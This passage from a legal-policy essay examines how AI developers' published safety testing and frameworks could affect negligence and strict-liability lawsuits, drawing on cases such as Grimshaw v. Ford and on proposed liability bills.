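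The same court allowed evidence of knowledge in *Slaughter v. The City of New York* (2020, FindLaw). Philip Morris, an adult living in a temporary housing shelter, was paralysed when he fell from a top bunk that had no guardrail, and he died within a few months. His wife testified that she and Morris had complained to a social worker about the missing guardrail. The shelter's maintenance director said that he and his staff knew sleeping in an unguarded top bunk was dangerous, and that they fitted guardrails to the top bunks people were going to use.

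The court repeated that breaking an internal policy stricter than reasonable care is not evidence of negligence. But it held that the testimony raised questions for trial about whether the shelter's operator knew, or should have known, that the bunk was dangerous and, if so, whether it should have fitted a guardrail. It dismissed the claims against the operator's parent company and the city because there was no evidence that either had notice of the danger.

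A New York judge who followed *Slaughter* might therefore exclude a developer's promise to run a particular filter but admit its finding that the model could help a novice make a weapon. The two can be hard to separate, because a system card may describe a danger and the safeguard against it in the same paragraph. The maintenance director's testimony had the same problem, since a jury would learn from it both that his staff thought the bunks dangerous and that they usually fitted guardrails. The judge could tell jurors to use the testimony only to decide whether the shelter knew of the danger, but some would probably conclude that a careful shelter fits guardrails.

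### Why liability might discourage testing

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan applies the argument about research to AI developers, starting with companies that make dangerous products of any kind. These companies already have some reason not to look for problems, because bad test results can damage their reputations and attract unwanted attention. Lawsuits give them another reason. A company that has investigated a risk can point to its diligence, but its records may also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew it might.

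Ramakrishnan thinks the problem could be worse for AI. Regulators can require makers of cars and chemicals to test their products or report dangers, which partly counteracts the temptation not to look for them. He sees no comparable regime for AI, although some states have begun to require developers to publish safety information. The public also depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks, because they have most of the expertise and the most advanced models. Some of the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are still poorly understood. He therefore finds it "quite disturbing" that tort law may hinder research into AI's risks.

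The incentive can affect how a company releases a model as well as how it tests one. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Releasing the weights therefore makes misuse more likely but can make the developer harder to sue. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law at least gives the developer a reason to hesitate, because a jury may decide that releasing the weights was careless. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, would not provide that reason to hesitate.

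Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best of the available liability rules, and he does not conclude that courts should keep developers' documents from juries. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harms they cause, or that do not use independent evaluators. However, he doubts that any change to liability could fully overcome the incentive to avoid investigating risks, especially when a disaster could cost more than the developer owns. He therefore wants regulation that requires developers to investigate and reduce risks before release, and that empowers independent experts or officials to check that they do it well.

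One of his own examples shows why a developer might still want to test and publish. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI answered that its model GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". A company that had published nothing could not have used this defence. The family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers, so both sides have reason to argue about what the testing involved.

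The developers' recent behaviour fits the theory only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI described their models' dangerous abilities more bluntly in 2026 than in 2025, although OpenAI was facing a growing number of lawsuits. Anthropic weakened its commitments over the same period. This is roughly what one would expect if companies worried more about their commitments than their findings. But competition could explain the weaker commitments, and new laws or more capable models could explain the blunter warnings.

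### The Pinto study

The best-known example of a safety study that hurt the company behind it comes from the car industry. In 1972 a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a freeway caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and seriously injured her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. An appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

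Many people associate the case with an internal Ford study that put a price on human life. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reproduces its figures. Ford estimated that a design change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued the benefit at $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, for a total of $49.6 million. Fitting the change to 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks would have cost $137.5 million, so the study found that the change was not worthwhile.

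Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University's law school, thinks the study was badly flawed. Ford took the $200,000 from what courts typically awarded the families of people who had died. Those awards mainly replace lost income and do not measure how much people would pay to avoid a risk of dying, which economists call the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 workers accepts $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. American transport regulators were using the $9.1 million figure when Viscusi wrote. With Ford's other estimates unchanged, any value above about $690,000 per death would have made the design change worthwhile.

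Ford's study shows less about the Pinto than its reputation suggests. Ford prepared it for an expected federal safety rule in 1973, the year after the crash, so it cannot have guided the design of the car that burned. It also examined fires after rollovers rather than rear impacts. Viscusi reports that lawyers nevertheless used it in court to portray Ford as callous.

The appeal court emphasised other evidence. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable in rear collisions at quite low speeds, and a 1971 report had recommended delaying protective devices for fuel tanks until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The court criticised Ford for weighing lives against profits, so *Grimshaw* gives some support to the fear that juries and judges will punish a company for making the calculation. But Ford had also sold a car that it knew to be dangerous when a fairly cheap remedy was available,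 and it could have lost on the crash tests alone.

Viscusi describes several later cases of the same kind. In one, a Los Angeles jury in 1999 awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after a drunk driver hit a Chevrolet Malibu and six people suffered severe burns. The plaintiffs used a 1973 memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, and they said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that with a proper value for each life the benefit would have been $77 per car, so a sound analysis would have shown that moving the tank was worthwhile. The jury was therefore right to think GM had undervalued safety, even if the award was excessive. The trial judge later reduced it to about $1.1 billion.

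Viscusi counts ten punitive awards of at least $100 million against American car makers in injury cases, and says a company's risk analysis was prominent in five. The count does not show that the analyses caused the awards, because it includes only cases that ended in awards that large and leaves out any in which an analysis helped a manufacturer win or settle cheaply.

### Experiments with mock jurors

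In a study first reported in 2000, Viscusi gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of the same accident, changing only what the company had done beforehand. *Corporate risk analysis* argues that liability should depend on the safety decision, and that having done a risk analysis "should not itself be regarded as a reckless act".

In the main scenarios, a car maker decided not to change an electrical system, though the change would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages and said whether they would award any and, if so, how much. Each participant saw only one scenario. Viscusi tested two more scenarios in a second study with 206 people.

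| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the amount of the court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An analysis by a staff engineer that the company did not use (second study) | 89% | $3 million |
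| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety (second study) | 76% | $1 million |

The third version is the most troubling for companies. At $3 million a life, preventing ten deaths was worth $30 million, but the change cost $40 million. Under Learned Hand's formula the company was not negligent, yet most participants wanted to punish it, and the median award was ten times as high as for a company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure anchored the awards, because participants thought a penalty had to exceed it to have any effect.

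However, 85% of participants still wanted to punish the company in the first version, which had no analysis and had thought there might be some risk but not a significant one. The results therefore do not show that ignorance is a good defence. Analysing the risk changed the size of the typical award much more than the chance of an award. The final version suggests that a company can undo much of the harm to its case by explaining itself well. Viscusi (2002) likewise found that awards varied with how lawyers presented the analysis.

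Other scholars have disputed how much these experiments show. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the finding unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, accused a related set of punitive-damages experiments, some of them by Viscusi, of error and overreaching. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that another jury study, by Viscusi and Reid Hastie, made an inadequate case for reform. The experiments are also limited because participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for days and then have to persuade one another. A judge can also reduce an excessive award, as happened in *Grimshaw*. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did.

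The experiments also differ from a likely AI case. The car maker put a price on each life and decided that the safer design cost too much, whereas system cards do not usually price lives. In every version described here the company rejected the safety measure, so the results are weak evidence of how jurors would treat a developer that found a danger and added a safeguard that later failed. The results would apply more directly to an internal memo in which a developer calculated that a stronger biology filter would cost more in lost customers than the lives it was expected to save were worth.

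### What happened at General Motors

Viscusi's evidence on whether companies respond to such verdicts by doing less research comes mainly from GM. The company studied safety costs in detail in the 1970s. In 2014 it began recalling cars because a faulty ignition switch could cut the power during driving and stop the airbags from inflating. GM linked 13 deaths to the defect. Regulators fined it $35 million for failing to report the problem, and it commissioned an investigation that produced a 315-page report. Viscusi found no mention in the report of any systematic study weighing the costs and benefits of safety.

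He did find signs that GM was worried about written records. In a confidential memo, GM told staff not to use words such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "apocalyptic", "Titanic" and "catastrophic" in reports and presentations. "Catastrophic" is a standard term in AI developers' safety frameworks. In another memo, GM discouraged employees who drove company cars from writing comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen".

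Viscusi argues that fear of lawsuits probably helped to create this culture, but he admits that the causal link "is not known". GM could also have had studies that it did not share, or managers who neglected safety for other reasons. Its history better fits the narrower claim that GM became careful about what employees wrote down. The acting head of the federal road safety agency said that GM's engineers, investigators and lawyers had all known about the defect. GM had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million. Employees who know about a danger are less likely to get it fixed if they are not allowed to call it a danger.

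GM's silence was also expensive. By early 2015 its recalls had cost $4.1 billion, and it had set up a fund to compensate victims. Using GM's count of 13 deaths and the regulators' figure of $9.1 million per life, Viscusi calculates that fixing the switch would have been worth at least $118 million. That is more than the recall was expected to cost in 2007, so an honest analysis would have favoured it. A developer that tells its staff to avoid the word "bioweapon" may avoid an embarrassing exhibit in court, but it also makes its senior staff less likely to recognise the danger in time.

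### Ignorance as negligence

A developer cannot safely avoid liability by refusing to test, just as the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could not avoid it by going without working radios. Courts have applied similar reasoning to manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis and lung cancer sued companies that made asbestos products. A federal appeals court treated manufacturers as knowing what an expert in their field would know, and said they had a duty to test their products. The companies could not defend themselves by saying they had never studied how the dust affected insulation workers.

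An AI developer that ran no biology tests would face the same argument. Its competitors' system cards would strengthen that argument by showing that such tests are feasible and common, and that similar models have produced alarming results. As developers publish more, it becomes harder for any of them to claim that it had no reason to test.

Causation is the weak point in this reply. The plaintiff must show that the missing test would have made a difference, for example because the developer would have seen the result and added a filter. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, thinks plaintiffs often won't be able to prove this, because nobody can trace how more testing would have changed an opaque model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement once a plaintiff has strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*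 (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Not every court would go so far, and where courts insist on stricter proof, a developer could still benefit from not running the test.

A legislature can reduce that gain by making tests and disclosure compulsory, as Ramakrishnan recommends. The law would have to require both, because if it required only disclosure, a developer could comply while finding out very little.

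### Whether safety reviews should be confidential

Another possible answer is to let companies investigate themselves in private. Some federal courts have recognised a self-critical analysis privilege, which allows an organisation to withhold candid reviews of its own performance from its opponent in a lawsuit. It began with a 1970 case in which a federal court in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. The privilege rests on the same argument as the case against punishing risk analyses, which is that people will not criticise their own work honestly if a plaintiff's lawyer may use the criticism against them.

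The privilege for critical self-analysis is weak. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of safety meetings held before his accident. The court said the privilege usually requires that the document contain a critical self-analysis, that the public have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and that disclosure be likely to reduce that flow. The organisation must also have expected the document to stay confidential and have kept it so.

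The court decided that even if the privilege existed, it did not cover routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. It reasoned that companies have other strong reasons to carry out such reviews, above all to prevent accidents and the lawsuits that follow, and that this incentive outweighed any harm from disclosure. That reasoning contradicts the prediction that companies will stop reviewing their safety, although the court relied on its view of ordinary business incentives and had no data on how often companies conduct reviews. Eight years later the Ninth Circuit noted that it had still not recognised the privilege. California's state courts are even less likely to recognise it, because only the legislature can create a new evidentiary privilege there. A state appeal court rejected this one for that reason in 1996.

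Congress gave hospitals much firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can report errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies reports from many providers and recommends improvements. With narrow exceptions, plaintiffs cannot obtain these reports or use them as evidence in federal or state court. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other information the hospital keeps separately, so an injured patient can still prove what happened without seeing the hospital's report. Florida's highest court held in 2017 that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep.

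A similar law for AI might protect a developer's report to an independent body about a failed safeguard, while leaving server logs and test results available to victims. Other developers could then learn about the failure before they repeated it. Viscusi proposes a different protection for product makers. If a company's analysis followed government methods and found a safety measure not worth its cost, the company could show the analysis to the jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it first. A company that rejected a measure its own analysis had found worthwhile would get no protection. This proposal would be hard to apply to AI catastrophes, because no government method yet gives a reliable probability that a particular model will help someone cause an epidemic.

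Neither *Dowling* nor the patient-safety law would help a developer keep a published system card from a jury, because both depend on confidentiality. A broad privilege might lead developers to publish less, since they could protect an awkward finding by putting it in a confidential report. A legislature could try to prevent this by requiring developers to publish their test results and protecting only their internal discussion of what the results meant. It would then have to decide whether to protect a sentence such as "we do not think this filter will hold", which other developers would need to know about and a victim's lawyer would most want to read to a jury.

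## Proposals to protect developers that comply, or to make fault irrelevant

A privilege would keep some of a developer's documents from the jury. Two other reforms would leave the documents public but change their role in court. The first would give a developer a defence if it met certain conditions, such as publishing and following a safety framework, even if a jury might otherwise have found it careless. The second, strict liability, would make a developer pay for a catastrophe that its model caused however careful it had been, so the victims would not need its documents to prove notice or breach.

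### Ball's certification scheme

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) works out the first idea in detail. Dean Ball, a policy writer, was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. He accepts that developers should answer in court for many kinds of harm, but not for what other people do with their models.

Under his plan, a legislature would set up a government commission to license private standards bodies, which would have to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry. A developer could apply to the body of its choice for certification. The body would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer against them once a year. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that others caused by misusing its models. It would lose the immunity if it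 was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it broke the standards and the body withdrew its protection.

The commission would audit the private bodies too. If one of them ignored a developer's violations, the commission could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball wants developers to fear this so that they do not all choose the most lenient body. He admits that it is a "blunt instrument", and a commission might hesitate to expose several leading companies to lawsuits because one of them had committed violations. The proposal leaves open whether revoking a licence after an attack would let the victims of that attack sue.

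The immunity would cover a criminal's use of a model to shut down a water supply. It would not cover a model that escapes from the developer's own tests, so OpenAI could not have used it to defend against a tort claim by Hugging Face. It also would not affect claims under consumer protection statutes, such as the main claim in California's lawsuit.

Ball would accept weaker protection. For example, full immunity could end at a certain number of deaths or at $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer might have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the court would assume it was careful unless the victims produced enough evidence that it was not. The presumption could also replace immunity altogether. Under a presumption, victims could win by producing test logs that showed a certified filter seldom worked, whereas under full immunity a broken promise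 would help them only if it was bad enough to show gross negligence.

Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone network, and that nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster made calls. He adds that foreseeability cannot usefully limit a developer's liability, because people use intelligence for everything and almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. However, unlike a phone company, an AI developer may test whether its product can help a novice make a weapon and then publish the result. A system card can identify one dangerous use among millions, along with a safeguard against it, and a court could hold the developer responsible for that use without holding it responsible for all the others.

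He also criticises the tort system for wasting money. By his account, victims receive roughly half of what defendants pay, while a federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85%. But his scheme includes no compensation fund, and victims of an attack would get nothing from a certified developer that was careless but not grossly careless.

### Bills that reward publication

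Lawmakers have proposed simpler schemes that protect developers mainly in return for publishing documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would apparently not have covered a cyberattack that criminals directed themselves.

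A developer would have qualified for immunity if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had "adhered to" the protocol before releasing the model. The last condition, which some critics of the bill overlooked, would have made a company's compliance with its own framework legally decisive. A plaintiff who proved that the developer had skipped a promised test before release could have defeated the immunity, but would still have had to prove negligence. The condition covered only conduct before release, so a developer that turned off a promised monitor a year later would have kept its immunity unless turning it off was reckless.

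A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify under the bill by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements under the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement that let a US federal agency test its models, though the models did not have to pass. A developer could omit the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.

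The threshold was strange because a developer whose carelessness contributed to 99 deaths and injuries could be liable for all of them, but might have been immune if there had been one more victim. Under Ball's suggested limit, the developer's protection instead weakens as the harm grows.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying that its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported another one. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intention or recklessness is not the usual test for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that this test set the bar "very low". The bill never got out of committee. Its deadline was extended three times before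 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July, the governor signed a different law that requires independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (U.S. Congress, 2025). VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. The bill is much narrower than SB 3444. It would protect a developer from liability for a model's errors only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, was using the model to serve a client. It might help a developer if an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation and a dam failed, but it would not help a developer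 whose model had assisted a terrorist.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, which is similar to a system card, and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. If it discovered a serious new way the model could fail, it would have 30 days to update the documents. It would lose its immunity if a missed deadline caused a later injury, or if it acted recklessly. In a lawsuit, the parties would therefore argue about when the developer discovered the problem, much as they would about notice in a negligence case.

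Lummis's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denied that the bill created "blanket immunity for AI". AIP's legislative tracker entry, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

The political prospects for a liability shield worsened in autumn 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was planning a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). A week later, Lori Trahan, a Democratic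 congresswoman, released a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The wording of such a law would determine whether it also displaced negligence suits in state courts.

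### Whether developers would write their own immunity

A law that rewards compliance may let the developer decide what it has to comply with. SB 3444 listed topics for the safety protocol to cover, including capability thresholds, but required only an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer "may take" if a model reached a threshold. A developer could therefore have become immune by promising very little and keeping that promise. Munis quotes Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, as calling this "a very weak requirement" in exchange for nearly total protection.

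The other proposals try to bring in an outside standard. The RISE Act would require a model card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which would stop one company from falling behind the rest. It would not help if the whole industry was careless, as Hand thought tugboat owners might be in *The T.J. Hooper*. Ball's private bodies would write their own standards, but they would compete for developers' business and might hire developers' former employees. He suggests making the bodies' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry. In an earlier essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball considered letting companies establish the best practices that would earn a safe harbour. He worried mainly that courts would gradually weaken the protection, and did not discuss the possibility that the companies would set the standard too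 low.

A rebuttable presumption answers the objection better than immunity does, because a court can still decide whether the standard was good enough. Texas law already presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product's design met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk. The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's decision that the standard was adequate.

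In *Toyota Motor Sales v. Reavis* (2021), a Texas appeals court considered a crash in which another vehicle hit a family's Lexus from behind. The front seats collapsed backwards, and two young children sitting behind them suffered serious brain injuries. Toyota relied on the seats' compliance with a 1960s federal standard for seat strength. The family persuaded the jury that the standard was inadequate, and Toyota was held liable for the design despite the presumption.

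A court should be at least as willing to question the adequacy of a standard that a company wrote for itself. An AI developer could not invoke the Texas presumption by pointing to its own safety framework, because the framework is not a mandatory federal standard. But a legislature could write a similar rule for certified developers. Victims could then rebut the presumption with the developer's own tests, if these showed that a safeguard could satisfy the certifier and still fail against a determined attacker, or by proving that the developer had withheld the test results from the certifier.

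Compliance can already help a company avoid punitive damages, as Hurwitz and Lu found, even when it must still pay compensation. In *Stone Man v. Green* (1993), the Georgia Supreme Court held that punitive damages are generally improper when a defendant has followed environmental and safety regulations. The next year, in *General Motors v. Moseley*, a Georgia appeals court declined to treat this as an absolute rule. GM's pickup trucks met the federal standard for fuel systems, but there was evidence that GM knew the fuel tanks were dangerously placed. The court still overturned the jury's award, for other reasons.

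An AI developer that had followed its framework could use that fact in the same way, though less persuasively if its engineers had told it that the framework's main safeguard did not work. A rule that removed only punitive damages would still encourage developers to write careful frameworks and follow them, without reducing victims' compensatory damages.

### Why Weil thinks negligence misses the main risk

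Weil would move the law in the opposite direction. In the 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts in negligence cases consider only whether the defendant took well-established precautions. If a driver hits someone with a large car, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. If a developer carries out the usual tests and safety training, and a criminal gets round the safeguards to run an enormous scam, Weil thinks the developer will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

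Gabriel Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced models safe, so the best available precautions may not be enough. The safest choice may be to wait. But in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, he writes that under current law "simply not building or deploying" a system does not count as a reasonable precaution.

The filter example used earlier shows why this matters. The $20 million filter halved the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster to 1 in 20,000, which still leaves an expected loss of

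0.00005 × $1 trillion = $50 million a year

A developer that installs the filter has been careful, so under negligence law it pays none of this $50 million. If the model is worth $40 million a year before the cost of the filter, the developer gains $20 million by selling it, but society as a whole loses $30 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to count the $50 million among its own costs and would do better to keep the model off the market.

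US law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. These are uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks that courts could put the development of advanced AI in this category, or that legislatures could tell them to. A developer would reply that AI is not uncommon, because more than a billion people use it. The outcome may depend on whether the court defines the activity as using chatbots or as training the largest models, which only a few companies do.

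Weil may also define negligence too narrowly. In the *Syngenta* litigation, farmers complained that the company had sold its seed too early, and they won a negligence verdict. Developers' own documents could help a plaintiff make a similar argument. Anthropic has withheld one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, and safety frameworks commonly require adequate safeguards before release. A developer whose framework provides for withholding a dangerous model would struggle to argue that waiting was not a precaution.

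### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a strict liability law for states to adopt. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) argues that proving negligence is "an impossible burden" for victims because developers hold the evidence about their design and safety decisions. Published system cards reduce that burden, but they seldom show whether a particular safeguard was working on a particular day.

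The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would apply to general-purpose models that could cause catastrophic harm, if their developer has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds would apply to the combined harm from a developer's models over 12 months. The bill would remove the need to prove fault at almost the same level of harm at which SB 3444 would have offered immunity.

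The bill would declare the development, training and release of such models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide whether they are. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design. If several developers contributed to a model, for example because one modified another's, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers could then divide the cost among themselves. Customers and most companies that build products on the models would not be liable. Victims would have six years to sue from the time they discovered the injury or should have discovered it, and terms of service could not force them into arbitration.

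A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for harm from any copy or modified version for five years, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The bill contains no such limit for models that stay on the developer's own servers. Read literally, it is harsher on developers that keep control of their models than on those that publish the weights. A court might narrow the difference by applying the common law's limits on liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

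### What the documents would still prove

Strict liability would remove one objection to using a company's promises against it. In the earlier example, one developer promised to run a filter, which failed on one day in a hundred, while the other promised nothing and had no filter. Under strict liability, both would pay for an attack on the day the filter failed, and the developer without a filter would also pay for attacks on the other 99 days. The first developer would therefore gain nothing by withdrawing its promise.

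Victims would still need to prove causation. FLI's model bill covers harm "caused by" a model but does not explain what this means when a terrorist uses one. SB 3444 used the broader phrase "caused or materially enabled". Under either wording, lawyers would argue about uplift, and the developer's studies of how much its model helps novices would be among the best evidence. Ramakrishnan worries that developers have an incentive not to investigate, and some of that incentive would remain.

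If a state left the question to its courts instead of passing FLI's bill, system cards would also help a judge decide whether developing the model was abnormally dangerous. A card that describes a serious danger remaining after every safeguard comes close to the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. The same description might help the developer in a negligence case, since it suggests that no reasonable precaution would have removed the danger. Weil would also require that the harm be foreseeable and arise from what makes the activity dangerous.

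The documents would probably matter most for punitive damages, which require malice or recklessness even when the underlying claim does not require fault. Weil wants to remove the malice or recklessness requirement for some AI cases. He is concerned that the worst disasters would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts, so the threat of paying compensation afterwards cannot deter developers from risking them. He would let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, and base the amount on the size of the disaster the developer had risked.

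This would work only if near misses were common. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, the awards could account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure against, but only ten times larger if there were ten. Courts would also need to estimate the probability and scale of a disaster that never happened, and the developer's threat scenarios and test results would be an obvious starting point. Weil concedes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that did not occur. He thinks courts have the power to allow it, but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

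### The case for keeping negligence

Strict liability can give a developer less reason to be careful than negligence does if the developer cannot afford to pay for the disaster. Suppose the developer in the filter example has only $300 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $30 million a year without the filter and $15 million with it. The filter saves it $15 million but costs $20 million, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, the developer also expects to pay $30 million without the filter, but it expects to pay nothing with the filter because it has taken reasonable care. Spending $20 million on the filter therefore saves it $30 million.

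The calculation assumes that courts would reliably recognise the missing filter as negligent, and a safety framework would help them do so. Besides punitive damages, Weil would address the problem of bankruptcy by requiring developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. An insurer might then demand the filter before selling a policy. But insurers would have to price a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and none could cover the largest ones in full.

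Strict liability could also keep useful models off the market. Weil argues that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm. That is true only if they receive most of the benefit. If a model helps scientists find a cheap cure, many of the people who gain will never pay the developer. Negligence law can take those gains into account, because a court weighing a precaution can consider what the public would lose if the developer took it.

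A negligence case also produces a decision about what a careful developer should have done, which a strict liability case may not. If a jury finds that running a model without a working monitor was careless, other developers learn that they need one. Under strict liability, a court could order a developer to pay for thousands of deaths without deciding whether the model needed a working monitor.

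## Does a published warning make a particular catastrophe foreseeable?

As long as negligence remains the rule, a developer can defend a lawsuit by arguing that nobody could have expected this particular disaster. Its lawyers would point out that no system card named the attacker, the pathogen or the city. The victims' lawyers would reply that the company had published a warning about exactly this sort of attack. Both statements could be true, because an event looks less foreseeable the more specifically it is described.

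### How closely the harm must match the warning

Section 29 of the third Restatement of Torts limits a defendant's liability to harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a friend's nine-year-old daughter, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the girl might have shot someone. He is not liable for the broken toe because it is not part of that risk. If the gun had gone off and hit a visitor, he would be liable even though he could not have predicted who would be hurt or how.

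Section 34 applies the same test when another person's independent act, such as a crime, helps to cause the harm. Section 19 covers conduct that is careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's wrongdoing. As under the older rule about the landlord who left the locks broken, a developer that switched off its biology filter could not escape liability by blaming the terrorist who then used the model to make a weapon. But if a biologist used the unfiltered model to write a fraudulent grant application, the developer would probably not be liable for the fraud, because the filter was not meant to prevent fraud.

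The Restatement does not specify how broadly a court should describe the risk. In *Town of Westport v. Monsanto* (2017), a Massachusetts town sued over PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, in the caulk of a school built in 1969. Monsanto had made the PCBs. According to the opinion on FindLaw, it had also run at least three studies between 1952 and 1955 of PCBs evaporating from latex paint. The air in painted rooms still contained raised PCB levels after a month, and Monsanto's American research staff recommended against using PCBs in indoor latex paint. The federal appeals court still ruled for Monsanto because the town had not shown that dangerous PCB levels from caulk were foreseeable in 1969.

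A developer that had tested its model only on viruses could make the same argument after an attack with a toxin. The argument would be harder to make if the developer's system card had covered biological weapons in general.

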